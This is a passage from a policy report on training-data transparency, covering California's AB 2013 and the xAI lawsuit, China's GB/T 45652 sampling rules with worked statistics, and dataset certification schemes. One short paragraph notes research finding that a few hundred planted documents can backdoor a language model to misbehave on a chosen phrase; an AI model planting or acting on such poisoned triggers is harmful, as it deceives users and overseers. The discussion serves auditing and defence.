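- the number of data points, which can be a general range
- the types of data points
- whether the data includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information, meaning combined data about groups of consumers

Another four concern where the data came from:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
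- whether they contain material under copyright, trademark or patent
- when the data was collected, and whether collection continues

The rest concern how the developer used the data:

- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- how and why the developer cleaned or changed them
- when it first used them
- whether it used synthetic data

The law provides no form and largely lets developers decide how much detail to give. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how legislators weakened the original requirement from "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" after opponents complained about feasibility and trade secrets. Legislators also narrowed the bill to generative AI. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill partly because employers might use AI to evaluate workers, but the narrower version does not cover a program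 that only gives workers a score, because that is not generative AI.

The first disclosures varied in detail. Shen and colleagues found that Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item. OpenAI published a short document listing broad categories such as public data, data from partners and synthetic data. Google posted a brief statement for all its generative AI services, which said that datasets "may" include copyrighted material, something illustrators could already have guessed.

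AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty. California's attorney general would probably sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. Private parties can sue under the same law only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is hard to prove. An author may be able to show that a developer copied a book, but the financial harm would usually come from the copying rather than the failure to disclose it. A private plaintiff who won could obtain only a court order or the return of lost money.

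### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. It argued that publishing a summary would destroy trade secrets and so take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also argued that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public".

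On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against the company while the case continued. An injunction required xAI to show that it would probably win. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. Bernal accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret.

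The speech claim depended on how strictly the court should examine the law. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law served a compelling interest and was closely fitted to it. Courts are more lenient toward laws that regulate commercial speech, which includes some facts that sellers must give their customers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of Bernal's reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because customers might use them to decide, for example, whether to rely on a model for medical questions, based on whether it had trained on medical data.

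Bernal therefore applied an intermediate test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but not a likelihood. Later evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. He also rejected the vagueness claim for the time being, because the twelve items make clear enough what a summary should contain.

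xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard arguments on 18 November 2026. The company said that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that the law asks only for high-level facts and that xAI had still not named a specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends, a fair question about a statute whose list of topics is open-ended. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and developers must meanwhile keep complying. The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, so the constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins it.

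The same appeals court recently blocked part of another California disclosure law. It let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy but temporarily blocked required reporting of indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The court could also treat some of AB 2013's items differently from others, although the two laws require companies to disclose very different facts.

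Trade-secret law can protect a valuable selection of public material, so xAI's claim has some basis. A list of exactly which sources improved a model, and in what proportions, would save a competitor many expensive experiments. But AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose proportions, and Popular AI found that xAI's published disclosure names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. If that is enough to comply, compliance reveals few secrets and gives consumers very little information. Requiring much more detail would make the summaries more useful but would also strengthen the trade-secret claim.

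### How much disclosure each aim requires

Shen and colleagues argue that legislators expect summaries to achieve aims that need other kinds of disclosure. They call this the specification gap and distinguish five levels of disclosure. The last column of this table applies the levels to a copyright example, in which a novelist suspects that a developer trained on her book.

| Level | What the developer provides | What the novelist learns |
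|---|---|---|
| 1a: dataset information | An account of the contents and processing | That the data includes copyrighted books |
| 1b: supply-chain information | An account of how it obtained the data and on what terms | That the developer licensed books from certain publishers |
| 2a: membership access | A yes or no answer about a particular item | Whether her book is in the data |
| 2b: subset access | Part of the data or a sample | Very little, unless the part happens to include her book |
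| 2c: full access | All the data | Whether her book is there, in which edition and how many times |

Both AB 2013 and the European template stay at level 1. That may be enough for someone who wants to know in general whether a developer buys licences. Someone who wants to know about one book needs level 2a, which no current law requires. The same applies to people who want to find out whether their own personal information was used. Checking whether the data represents a population fairly takes a large random sample or the whole dataset. (Article 10 of the AI Act sets separate quality standards for the data behind high-risk systems.)

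Knowing that a book is in the data may not help its author if training on it was lawful. Since the American rulings of June 2025, how a developer obtained a book may matter more than whether it trained on it. Level 1b could therefore help authors if developers named their sources precisely, but the European template lets them leave licensors and many private datasets unnamed.

The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give copyright owners something close to level 2a. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used their work could ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena. The developer would have to hand over copies of the owner's works that it had used, or records identifying them. If it refused, a court would presume that the developer had copied the works unless the developer proved otherwise. Senator Peter Welch introduced the bill in 2024 and again in July 2025.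 It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024 would have required developers to send the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works they used, but it lapsed with the previous Congress.

A subpoena would work best alongside a public summary, because an owner needs some reason to suspect a particular developer, and a summary that named a dataset of novels could provide one. But if a developer denied using a book, the owner would struggle to check that without access to the data, because outside tests of a finished model are often inconclusive.

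### Enforcement and incentives

Even when a law requires the right facts, a developer's summary can still be false. Shen and colleagues call this problem the enforcement gap and compare it with the enforcement of nutrition labeling in the United States, which many advocates of AI transparency treat as a model. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Claims about training data can be even harder to check, because inspectors can test food in a laboratory, but no test of a chatbot shows whether people consented to the use of their data.

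Honest disclosure can also expose a developer to lawsuits. Admitting to the use of copyrighted books gives their owners evidence, while staying vague in California risks penalties of $2,500 per violation. Europe's much larger fines give developers a stronger reason to be specific, but only if the AI Office is willing to impose them for vagueness. Europe also has a standard template and a named regulator, two of the remedies that Shen and colleagues recommend. The poor grades in August suggest that these were not enough to produce detailed summaries, though enforcement, including fines, only began that month.

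Even accurate summaries may not change what developers do, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Consumers can't switch to a model with better data if every capable model has trained on most of the web. Developers may also respond by declaring too much. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because overstating carried less legal risk than omitting it. Google's statement that its datasets may include copyrighted material similarly protects the company without identifying any of that material.

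### What defenders expect from summaries

Defenders of the laws don't expect most customers to read the summaries closely. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about systems becoming part of daily life, and that disclosure laws can weaken this control. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says accountability, competition and democratic oversight require transparency. It expects basic facts about training data to help people spot copyright problems and bias. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works it got from other people.

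Journalists and researchers are the most likely readers of these summaries, and Shen and colleagues propose designing the summaries for them. The AI Accountability Lab could compare related models from Anthropic and Mistral because both companies had published separate summaries. It could also point out that xAI had not mentioned abuse material, because the template included a question about illegal content. Without the duty to publish, the lab could not have made either finding in this form. Regulators can also compare a published summary with the developer's files if they later obtain them.

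In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) doubts that more detail of the same kind would be enough. A summary may list what is in a dataset without explaining why the developer chose it, and Orr thinks people need the reasons to contest the choice. His example is web crawling. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers find and prioritise pages. Research on other crawlers suggests that such methods can favour older, well-linked sites in English. A list of domains would show the resulting imbalance but not the rule that caused it.

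Orr also argues that documentation written afterwards turns improvised decisions into a neat story. The Swiss Apertus project supports this, since its team left important data out of a training run without noticing, and a later explanation could make the accident look like a choice. Requiring companies to give reasons would not solve the problem by itself, because they can be as vague about their reasons as about their sources, and a regulator would find a stated reason even harder to check than a list of datasets. Records made at the time of each decision, such as crawler settings and the results of trial runs, would be better evidence. They would also reveal far more about how a company builds its models, so developers would have a stronger case for showing them only to an inspector.

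## Inspecting a dataset by sampling: China's national standard

An inspector with access to a developer's files still needs to know which records to ask for and what makes a dataset fail. The Standardization Administration of China's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) sets out both. The standard, GB/T 45652, took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public. It requires them to record where their data came from, as the European and Californian laws partly do, and limits what the data may contain. Companies can use its assessment method to check their own data, as can outside bodies assessing them. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud business helped draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

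Two companion standards took effect on the same day. GB/T 45654 covers the whole service and contains the list of risks that the data standard relies on. It is available in English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). GB/T 45674, the Standardization Administration of China's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), covers labelling.

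### Sources and records

A provider must assess each source when it collects data and sample the data again before training. It must leave out any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Content counts as illegal or harmful if it carries one of 29 risks listed in GB/T 45654, which include inciting subversion, sex discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy.

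Neither standard sets a sample size for the 5% check, and the assessor looks at only a tenth of the provider's own records of that check. If a provider read 100 items from each source, a source with 8% harmful content would pass about 18% of the time.

The records a provider must keep depend on where the data came from.

| Origin of the data | What the provider must have |
|---|---|
| Websites | The web address |
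| Other organisations or individuals | The names of the dataset and its supplier, and a contract, licence or other legal authorisation |
| Open-source datasets | Compliance with the licence, or separate permission |
| Users of the provider's services | The service, an identifier for the user, and a record of the user's authorisation |
| Generative AI services, for fine-tuning data | The company, the version, the date and an identifier for the data |

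Each item must carry its source details as metadata, and an assessor checks at least 1,000 items from each type of source. If a court later finds that one supplier's data was unlawful, the provider should be able to find every item from that supplier. A provider that buys data must also review the seller's promises about it and the evidence for them. Europe's template requires much less detail, but developers must publish their answers, whereas the Chinese records stay with the provider.

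Each type of data, such as code, images or text in one language, must come from at least two sources, and each source must supply at least 1% of that type. A split of 99% to 1% is enough. Read literally, the 1% minimum also limits a provider to 100 sources per type, so a provider that scrapes text from millions of websites could not comply if every site counts as a source. The provider could count the whole crawl as one source, but then the 5% limit would apply only to the crawl as a whole, and a thoroughly objectionable website could be included. If a provider uses foreign data, it must combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data in the same training batch. According to CSET, "foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

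The provider must then filter all the data with methods such as keyword lists, classifiers and human spot checks, using separate tools for each language. Afterwards, an assessor samples at least 1,000 of the processed items. If any contain illegal or harmful content, the provider must already have recorded them and kept them out of training.

To protect intellectual property, the provider must have a written policy, a named person in charge and a channel for complaints, and it must not train on material it finds to be infringing. The assessor again samples 1,000 items and looks for records of the main infringement risks. The check's reliability depends on those records, because reading an essay doesn't reveal whether its owner agreed to its use.

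GB/T 45652 also recommends that providers look for poisoned data, though they can pass without doing so. Attackers plant such data to weaken a model or to make it give wrong answers to particular inputs.

### Extra duties for fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data must meet all of these requirements and several more. The provider must check that the data suits its purpose and look for factual errors. Data for a specialised field must follow that field's rules. If the data came from another AI model, the provider needs a procedure for finding false statements the model invented. The provider must also record and publish when and how it changed the data between rounds of training, although the assessor checks only that the records exist. After filtering, fine-tuning data should contain no known risky content.

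When a provider trains a model to behave well, GB/T 45652 requires it to use data consistent with "human values or ethics", a phrase the standard doesn't define. The assessor looks for a written policy and an explanation of how the provider chose the data. The standard also recommends, but doesn't require, a procedure for finding and dealing with prompts, labels and distilled data (answers taken from another model) that conflict with those values. A company can therefore pass without any means of checking whether its data follows its policy.

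Under GB/T 45674, the labelling standard, the person who writes a label can't also review it, and a reviewer must approve every label meant to make the model safer. If more than 5% of these safety labels fail the check, the whole batch is void. The standard recommends at least 200 examples for each listed risk.

One of the standard's sample preference pairs responds to a request for help downloading pirated software. The preferred answer refuses and cites copyright law, while the rejected one says piracy saves money and offers download addresses. Preference training needs bad answers like this, so GB/T 45674 requires only the preferred answers to be free of risky content. But under GB/T 45652, providers should filter such content out of fine-tuning data altogether. Taken literally, that would delete the rejected answers. An assessor therefore has to read the two standards together and check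 which answer in each pair the provider marked as preferred.

### The final test

The last stage tests the finished training set in two ways. Reviewers check at least 4,000 items drawn at random from all the training data, and at least 96% must be free of risky content. Software screens at least 10% of the data, using tools such as keyword lists and classifiers, and at least 98% of that portion must be free of risky content. GB/T 45654 applies both tests separately to each kind of data, such as text or images.

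A sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate a common feature of a dataset. If a share *p* of the sample is risky, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the sample size. For *p* = 0.04 and *n* = 4,000, this gives 0.6 percentage points. If a dataset only just passes, with 160 risky items in the sample, probably between 3.4% and 4.6% of the whole dataset is risky. The size of the dataset hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so the estimate is about as precise for a billion documents as for a million. At one item a minute, reading the sample takes under two working weeks.

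The pass mark allows up to 4% of items to be risky, which is 40 million in a dataset of a billion. This table gives the chance that datasets of that size would pass the reading test.

| Risky share | Risky items in a billion | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 million | Over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 35 million | About 96% |
| 4% | 40 million | About 52% |
| 4.5% | 45 million | About 7% |
| 5% | 50 million | About 0.2% |

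These figures assume that the reviewers make no mistakes. If they missed a fifth of the risky items, a dataset with 5% risky content would appear to have 4%. The figures also assume a single draw, but the standard doesn't limit the number of attempts. A provider whose dataset had 4.5% risky content would pass about half the time if it drew ten samples and reported the best one. An outside assessor who draws the sample once would prevent this.

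The software test has a stricter pass mark. If the software recognised every risky item, a billion-item dataset could pass both tests with about 20 million of them. If it missed half, the limit would be about 40 million. A provider could also use the same software to filter the dataset and to test it, since neither standard requires a different tool. The test would then find nothing, because the filter would already have removed everything the software can recognise.

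The earlier check of 1,000 processed items is much more demanding than the final test. If 1% of a dataset were harmful, a random sample of 1,000 items would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing no harmful items. An assessor who applied this check strictly would stop a dataset with tens of millions of unrecorded harmful items before the final test. But the assessment method in GB/T 45654 omits this check, so a company that follows only that method faces the looser limits.

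Sampling also depends on what counts as an item, which the standard does not define, so a novel and a one-line comment could each count as one. Developers may also repeat some files during training, as the Olmo 3 team did with code, and a sample of the stored items understates how much of the training data those files make up.

### Rare items

Suppose a dataset of a billion items contains 1,000 dangerous ones, or one in a million. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 includes at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.4%. For a 95% chance of seeing one, reviewers would need to draw about three million items, which would take one person 25 years of full-time work at one item a minute. Even if a dangerous item turned up in the sample of 4,000, the dataset would still pass, because the pass mark allows 160 of them.

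The software screens a tenth of the data, so it would probably process about 100 of the 1,000 dangerous items, and it might recognise all 100. But the pass mark allows two million flagged items among the 100 million screened, so 100 more would make no difference. A larger sample wouldn't fix this unless the standard also set a much lower limit for the most dangerous kinds of content.

Experiments published in 2025 found that a few hundred planted documents can be enough to make a language model misbehave when it encounters a chosen phrase, even if its training data is very large. These documents need not contain anything on the Chinese list. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models can also learn precise facts from a few documents, in which case hazardous science poses the same difficulty.

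### A recommended standard and a compulsory filing

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so a company doesn't break the law merely by departing from it. But China Briefing's *China's draft standard on AI application security classification* explains that regulators often use recommended standards as the benchmark for compliance with binding laws, including the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI.

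Article 17 of those measures requires any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and make a filing. Regulators apply this requirement broadly to chatbots and image generators open to the public. GB/T 45654 states that it supports this filing process and refers companies to GB/T 45652 for more detail on training data. A service that skips the filing risks removal in an enforcement sweep, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

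The fullest account of how filing works is Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk that drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Companies submitted a self-assessment report, their labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. They also gave officials accounts for testing the model before release, and sometimes had to fine-tune it several times before the officials were satisfied. The attachments Bit Wise lists don't include the training data or a sample of it. If this is still the practice, officials see the company's description of its data and test the model, but rarely need to open the dataset.

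By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed a filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that use a filed model had gone through a simpler registration. The notice doesn't report how any dataset scored, and in 2024 the government published only successful filings, so the totals show that companies are filing but not that they meet the data standard.

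CSET (2025) found it unclear how far Chinese companies would follow the standards while rushing to develop new models. Its 2026 translation of GB/T 45654 repeats this doubt about the stricter measures. In December 2025, more than a month after GB/T 45652 and GB/T 45674 took effect, CSET had not seen a public copy of the full final text of either standard.

Visible enforcement mostly concerns what models produce. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, reports that the authorities removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content in three months. He also says the rules formalised that November require companies to filter politically sensitive material from training data and put their chatbots through an ideological test.

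### Political content on the list

The standard's list of risks includes political content. Its first category, content that violates "socialist core values", includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity. The same category covers terrorism and pornography, and later ones cover discrimination, trade secrets and personal information. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, in its note on an earlier draft of the standard, describes an idea of safety that includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

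The 5% rule makes this censorship broader than a filter would. If a reviewer judged that 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles harmed China's "national image", the provider would have to exclude the whole newspaper, including its football results and recipes, whereas a filter would remove only the offending articles.

The sampling method doesn't depend on these aims. Another country could keep the sample sizes and replace the listed content with abuse images, stolen medical records or the pathogen data that Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict. (No item on the Chinese list names hazardous biology, although some of it might count as promoting terrorism or endangering people's health.) But the choice of list affects how reliable the results are. Two reviewers will usually agree on whether a file contains a passport number but may well disagree on whether an essay harms the national image,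 and a precise pass mark means little when reviewers can't apply the category consistently.

### Where sampling works

Sampling is good at measuring common features of a dataset. An inspector could use it to estimate how much of the data is in Chinese or contains personal information, or to check a developer's claim that it removed nearly all sexually explicit pages. Sampling also works well for checking whether a developer has recorded where its data came from. If all of 1,000 randomly chosen items carry a genuine source address, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the items in the dataset lack one. A company that had lost track of its files, as the Swiss Apertus team did, would struggle to pass such a check.

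Finding rare items requires searching the whole dataset. Software can compare every file with the digital fingerprints of known illegal images and find a single exact copy among billions of files. It can't do this for uncatalogued material, so the main safeguard there is the filter's accuracy. The Chinese standards require filtering but don't set a minimum detection rate. An inspector could measure that rate by planting 1,000 marked test items and counting how many the filter removes. If it missed 50, its miss rate for items of that kind would be about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. The result would apply to real data only if the planted items resembled it, and an attacker would try to write material that the test items didn't resemble.

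Smaller datasets are much easier to sample well. GB/T 45652 lets an assessor check the filtered fine-tuning data by drawing either 10% of it or 1,000 items. If 100 of Olmo 3's 200,000 preference pairs had a harmful answer marked as preferred, a sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them only about 39% of the time, whereas a 10% sample would almost certainly include several. Reading the 20,000 pairs in the larger sample would take one person about two months, a modest cost for a company training a model of that size.

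## Certifying datasets

Under China's standard, only the company, its assessor and perhaps a regulator learn how a dataset scored. A certificate would let buyers, authors and others who can't see the data rely on someone else's examination of it.

A certificate needs a standard that a dataset can clearly pass or fail, and an assessor with access to the files and their supporting records. It must also identify one fixed version of the dataset and give an expiry date. Few companies will pay for an assessment unless customers, courts or regulators treat certified data differently from uncertified data.

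### When a certified dataset changes

In a hypothetical case, a company sells developers 20,000 short stories for fine-tuning, under licences from 40 publishers. The standard requires that every story be licensed for AI training and that no publisher supply more than 10% of the stories. The assessor reads the 40 contracts, matches the titles in them to the files and counts each publisher's stories. The licences permit AI training on every story, and the largest publisher supplies 1,900, or 9.5%, so the dataset passes.

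The assessor then calculates a hash of the files and prints it on the certificate. A hash is a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even a comma, so a buyer can recalculate it to confirm that the files are the certified ones. The certificate expires after 18 months, when the first licence ends. (LG AI Research's *Legal Framework*, a Korean company's system for judging the legal risk of other people's datasets, lists the permitted period and territory under a separate heading from the licence.) Certification matters commercially because one large customer buys only certified data.

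| Later event | Does the hash change? | Does every story still have a licence? | Is every publisher within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company adds 300 stories scraped from a fan site | Yes | No | Yes |
| The company deletes 5,000 stories by smaller publishers | Yes | Yes | No, the largest now supplies 12.7% |
| A publisher ends its licence early | No | No | Yes |
| A developer trains on the largest publisher's stories ten times each and the rest once | No | Yes | Yes in the files, but that publisher supplies 51% of what the model trains on |

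Buyers can detect the first two changes from the hash. They need a public register of withdrawn certificates to learn of the third, and only someone with the developer's training records could detect the fourth.

When a dataset changes, the assessor may not have to repeat the whole assessment. Checking the 300 new stories is enough for the licence requirement, but the 10% limit depends on the whole collection and needs a fresh count. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, describe the same difficulty with government licences for AI systems, where regulators must decide which updates are large enough to require a new application. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has explored approving a medical device together with a plan for limited future changes to it. A dataset certifier could similarly give the company advance approval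 to add stories from the same 40 publishers under the same contracts.

### Clearing copyright in confidence

Christina Han proposed a copyright certificate in her 2021 article *Parasites or Boosters of Human Creativity?* A developer would show its training data to a designated body, which would check that the developer had cleared the rights in every item. In *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026), Rita Matulionyte assesses this idea alongside two others, publishing whole datasets and publishing only summaries.

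She accepts that certification could protect trade secrets and personal information, because bodies such as the FDA already examine companies' confidential files under strict duties of secrecy. It could also work for small or simple datasets, such as the short stories, where copyright clearly doesn't apply or every item has a clear licence.

Large datasets are much harder to certify. Many developers lack good records, and a collection may hold billions of items with no information about their owners. To tell whether copyright still protects an essay, the certifier may need to know who wrote it and when that person died. Even a known author may have transferred the rights to somebody else. Libraries faced this "orphan works" problem when they digitised old books, and Matulionyte expects it to recur on a much larger scale.

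The answer also depends on the country. American developers may rely on fair use, but the EU's AI Act calls for developers offering models in Europe to follow EU copyright law, even if they trained the models elsewhere. Only a court can settle some questions, such as whether an exception covers a particular use. If a certifier guessed wrong, a single judgment could undermine every certificate that relied on the guess. Even after a work is cleared, its author might want to know about its use, since many countries give authors the right to be named and to object to uses that damage their reputation.

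*Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) likewise describes comprehensive copyright management at this scale as impossible. Language models can compare contracts with files far faster than people can, so the number of items is becoming a weaker objection. At one cent per document, checking Olmo 3's 3.87 billion pre-training documents would cost about $39 million, which a leading developer could afford. However, software cannot find transfers of rights that were never recorded.

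### How good the records are

The best-known evidence on dataset licences, from *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), is now three years old. They audited 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections. On the sites that hosted the datasets, more than 70% of the licences were missing and more than half of the listed ones were wrong. Of the licences analysed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets and models, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author had chosen. The listed licence was often more permissive.

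The team searched papers, code repositories and the datasets' own pages for each author's licence, which reduced the share with no known licence from over 72% to 30%. A certifier could therefore fill in many missing licences, but would need experts to do it. These licences show only what the dataset's compiler permitted. As Mahari and colleagues point out, a compiler who gathered other people's text may have no copyright to license. A company can also ignore restrictions on the source of its data. The developers of WizardCoder, a programming model, licensed it for commercial use although its training data came from OpenAI models under terms that prohibited such use.

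More recent audits have found little improvement. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 1,015 datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences. These licences let anyone reuse the material but require each copy to include the licence text and a copyright notice. Only 3.5% of the datasets included the licence text, and 2.3% included both. Among applications on GitHub, where programmers have followed these conventions for longer, 74.2% included both.

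A certifier can't confirm permission to reuse a dataset from its label alone, because uploaders write the labels themselves, as *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) notes. Still, someone who chose a permissive label probably meant it, and a missing license file doesn't show that the owner objects to reuse.

Other documentation is also thin. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) found that, of 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face, 12.9% listed a task and 10.2% a language. An earlier audit, which Mbodji, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite in *SIEVE*, found that only 30.9% of dataset pages had any description. Those pages accounted for 95% of downloads, so the datasets people use are much better documented than the average upload. But even on the most popular pages, the section on biases and limitations averaged about 2% of the text. Only 7.1% of models on the site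 declare their training data, according to *Don't Trust the Label*.

### Matulionyte's alternative

Matulionyte proposes a general duty for developers to be transparent enough that rights holders can exercise their rights. Developers would choose how to meet it, and an industry code would explain which method suits which data. A developer might publish a dataset that contains no secrets, obtain a certificate for a confidential one, or answer authors' requests about particular works. Authors who thought the chosen method was inadequate could complain to an authority or go to court.

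Under Matulionyte's proposal, dataset creators would record the source, owner and licence of each item as far as is reasonable, and model trainers would record which data they used and how they processed it. Both would pass this information to the company that sells the AI system. Legislators would also clarify which uses need permission and set up a way to license works in bulk. Developers who made reasonable efforts to comply might have to remove a work or pay a licence fee, but would not owe damages.

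Limited liability would give a certificate the legal effect it needs, and better records would make it possible to certify larger datasets. This would help most with new collections, because nobody can go back and record the terms of pages that a crawler copied years ago. The plan also depends on copyright reforms that authors and AI companies are still fighting over. Without those reforms, a developer that can choose its method has good reason to choose the one that reveals the least.

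### Existing schemes

Fairly Trained, a US non-profit, has certified generative models since January 2024. Ed Newton-Rex, a former vice president of the AI company Stability AI, founded it. The Verge reported in *AI models that don't violate copyright are getting a new certification label* that Fairly Trained gives its label to companies that prove they had permission to use copyrighted training data. Claiming fair use is not enough to qualify.

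The label is given to the model, although the test concerns its training data. This avoids one weakness of the short-story certificate, because the developer has to account for what it trained on and not just for a collection it bought. But each new model needs its own assessment, even if the data stays the same. Nine companies had the label at launch, most of them makers of music generators. In March 2024, KL3M, which specialises in legal and financial text, became the first language model to receive it. Music companies can license whole catalogues, but a general chatbot trained on scraped web pages couldn't qualify unless its developer replaced most of the data.

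South Korea's framework law on the data industry, in force since April 2022, authorises the science ministry to promote certification of data quality and designate bodies to carry it out. This certification covers qualities such as accuracy and consistency, so a dataset could rate highly and still contain thousands of stolen articles.

The international standards series ISO/IEC 5259, published mostly in 2024, covers data quality for machine learning. One part defines measures such as completeness and balance but sets no universal pass marks, because the right level depends on the data's use. Another sets requirements for how an organisation manages data quality. A certificate based on that part would show that a company has a sound process, but buyers could easily mistake it for a finding about a particular dataset. The EU is also introducing a quality label for health datasets.

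### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act sets Europe's main legal standard for the quality of training data. It covers high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and policing. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also document where the data came from and how they prepared it, look for biases that could harm people, and identify gaps.

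These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still drafting the standard on dataset quality and governance. Once the Commission formally recognises such a standard, authorities will presume that developers who follow it comply with the parts of the law it covers.

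Article 10's data requirements depend on the "intended purpose" of a system, so they can't easily support a certificate for a dataset on its own. Ten thousand job applications from Finland might represent the people a Finnish hiring tool will assess, but be a poor basis for a tool used in Portugal. The duty also falls on the developer of the high-risk system, not on whoever sells or stores the data, so Article 10 isn't fully a dataset-level rule.

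Most developers of the listed systems will assess their own compliance. Some systems, including some biometric ones, require assessment by an outside body, which can obtain full access to the training data if necessary. Its certificate covers the system and lasts at most four years, or five for AI in regulated products, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act's recitals mention firms that certify data governance and the integrity of datasets. A developer can use their certification as evidence but remains responsible for meeting Article 10.

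### Certificates that a computer can check

Some requirements are simple enough for software to test. *SIEVE* is a plan for certifying datasets of computer code, where a typical question is whether a program builds, meaning it can be turned into something that runs. Mbodji and colleagues interviewed 18 researchers and engineers, who said they rarely found licensing problems themselves and usually heard about them from colleagues, talks or reviewers.

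Under the plan, a sponsor submits a dataset, identified by its hash, and sets the highest acceptable share of faulty items. A public random number determines the order in which volunteers check items. Others repeat the checks, and the results are kept in a shared log that nobody can rewrite. The certificate covers one property of one version, so a dataset could be certified as containing working programs but fail a check on licences.

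The statistics allow for checkers who look at the results as they go. With an ordinary 95% interval, someone who keeps sampling until the result looks good will pass bad datasets more than 5% of the time. *SIEVE* uses wider intervals that stay valid whenever the checking stops. If a share *p* of the first *t* items is faulty, the upper limit is the smallest rate *u* above *p* for which

*t* × [*p* ln(*p*/*u*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *u*))] ≥ ln(2 log₂(2*t*)/δ),

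where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The dataset passes once *u* is no higher than the acceptable share, fails once a matching lower limit reaches it, and otherwise stays pending.

In the paper's example, the acceptable share of faulty items is 0.5%, and checkers find 7 faults in 2,500 items, or 0.28%. Mbodji and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.48% and declare the dataset clean. But their own formula gives about 0.83%, and even an ordinary 95% interval has an upper limit of about 0.58%. Both are above 0.5%, so the dataset should still be pending. At the same fault rate, it would need about 11,000 checks to pass. The mistake doesn't invalidate the method, but it shows why outsiders should be able to recalculate a certificate.

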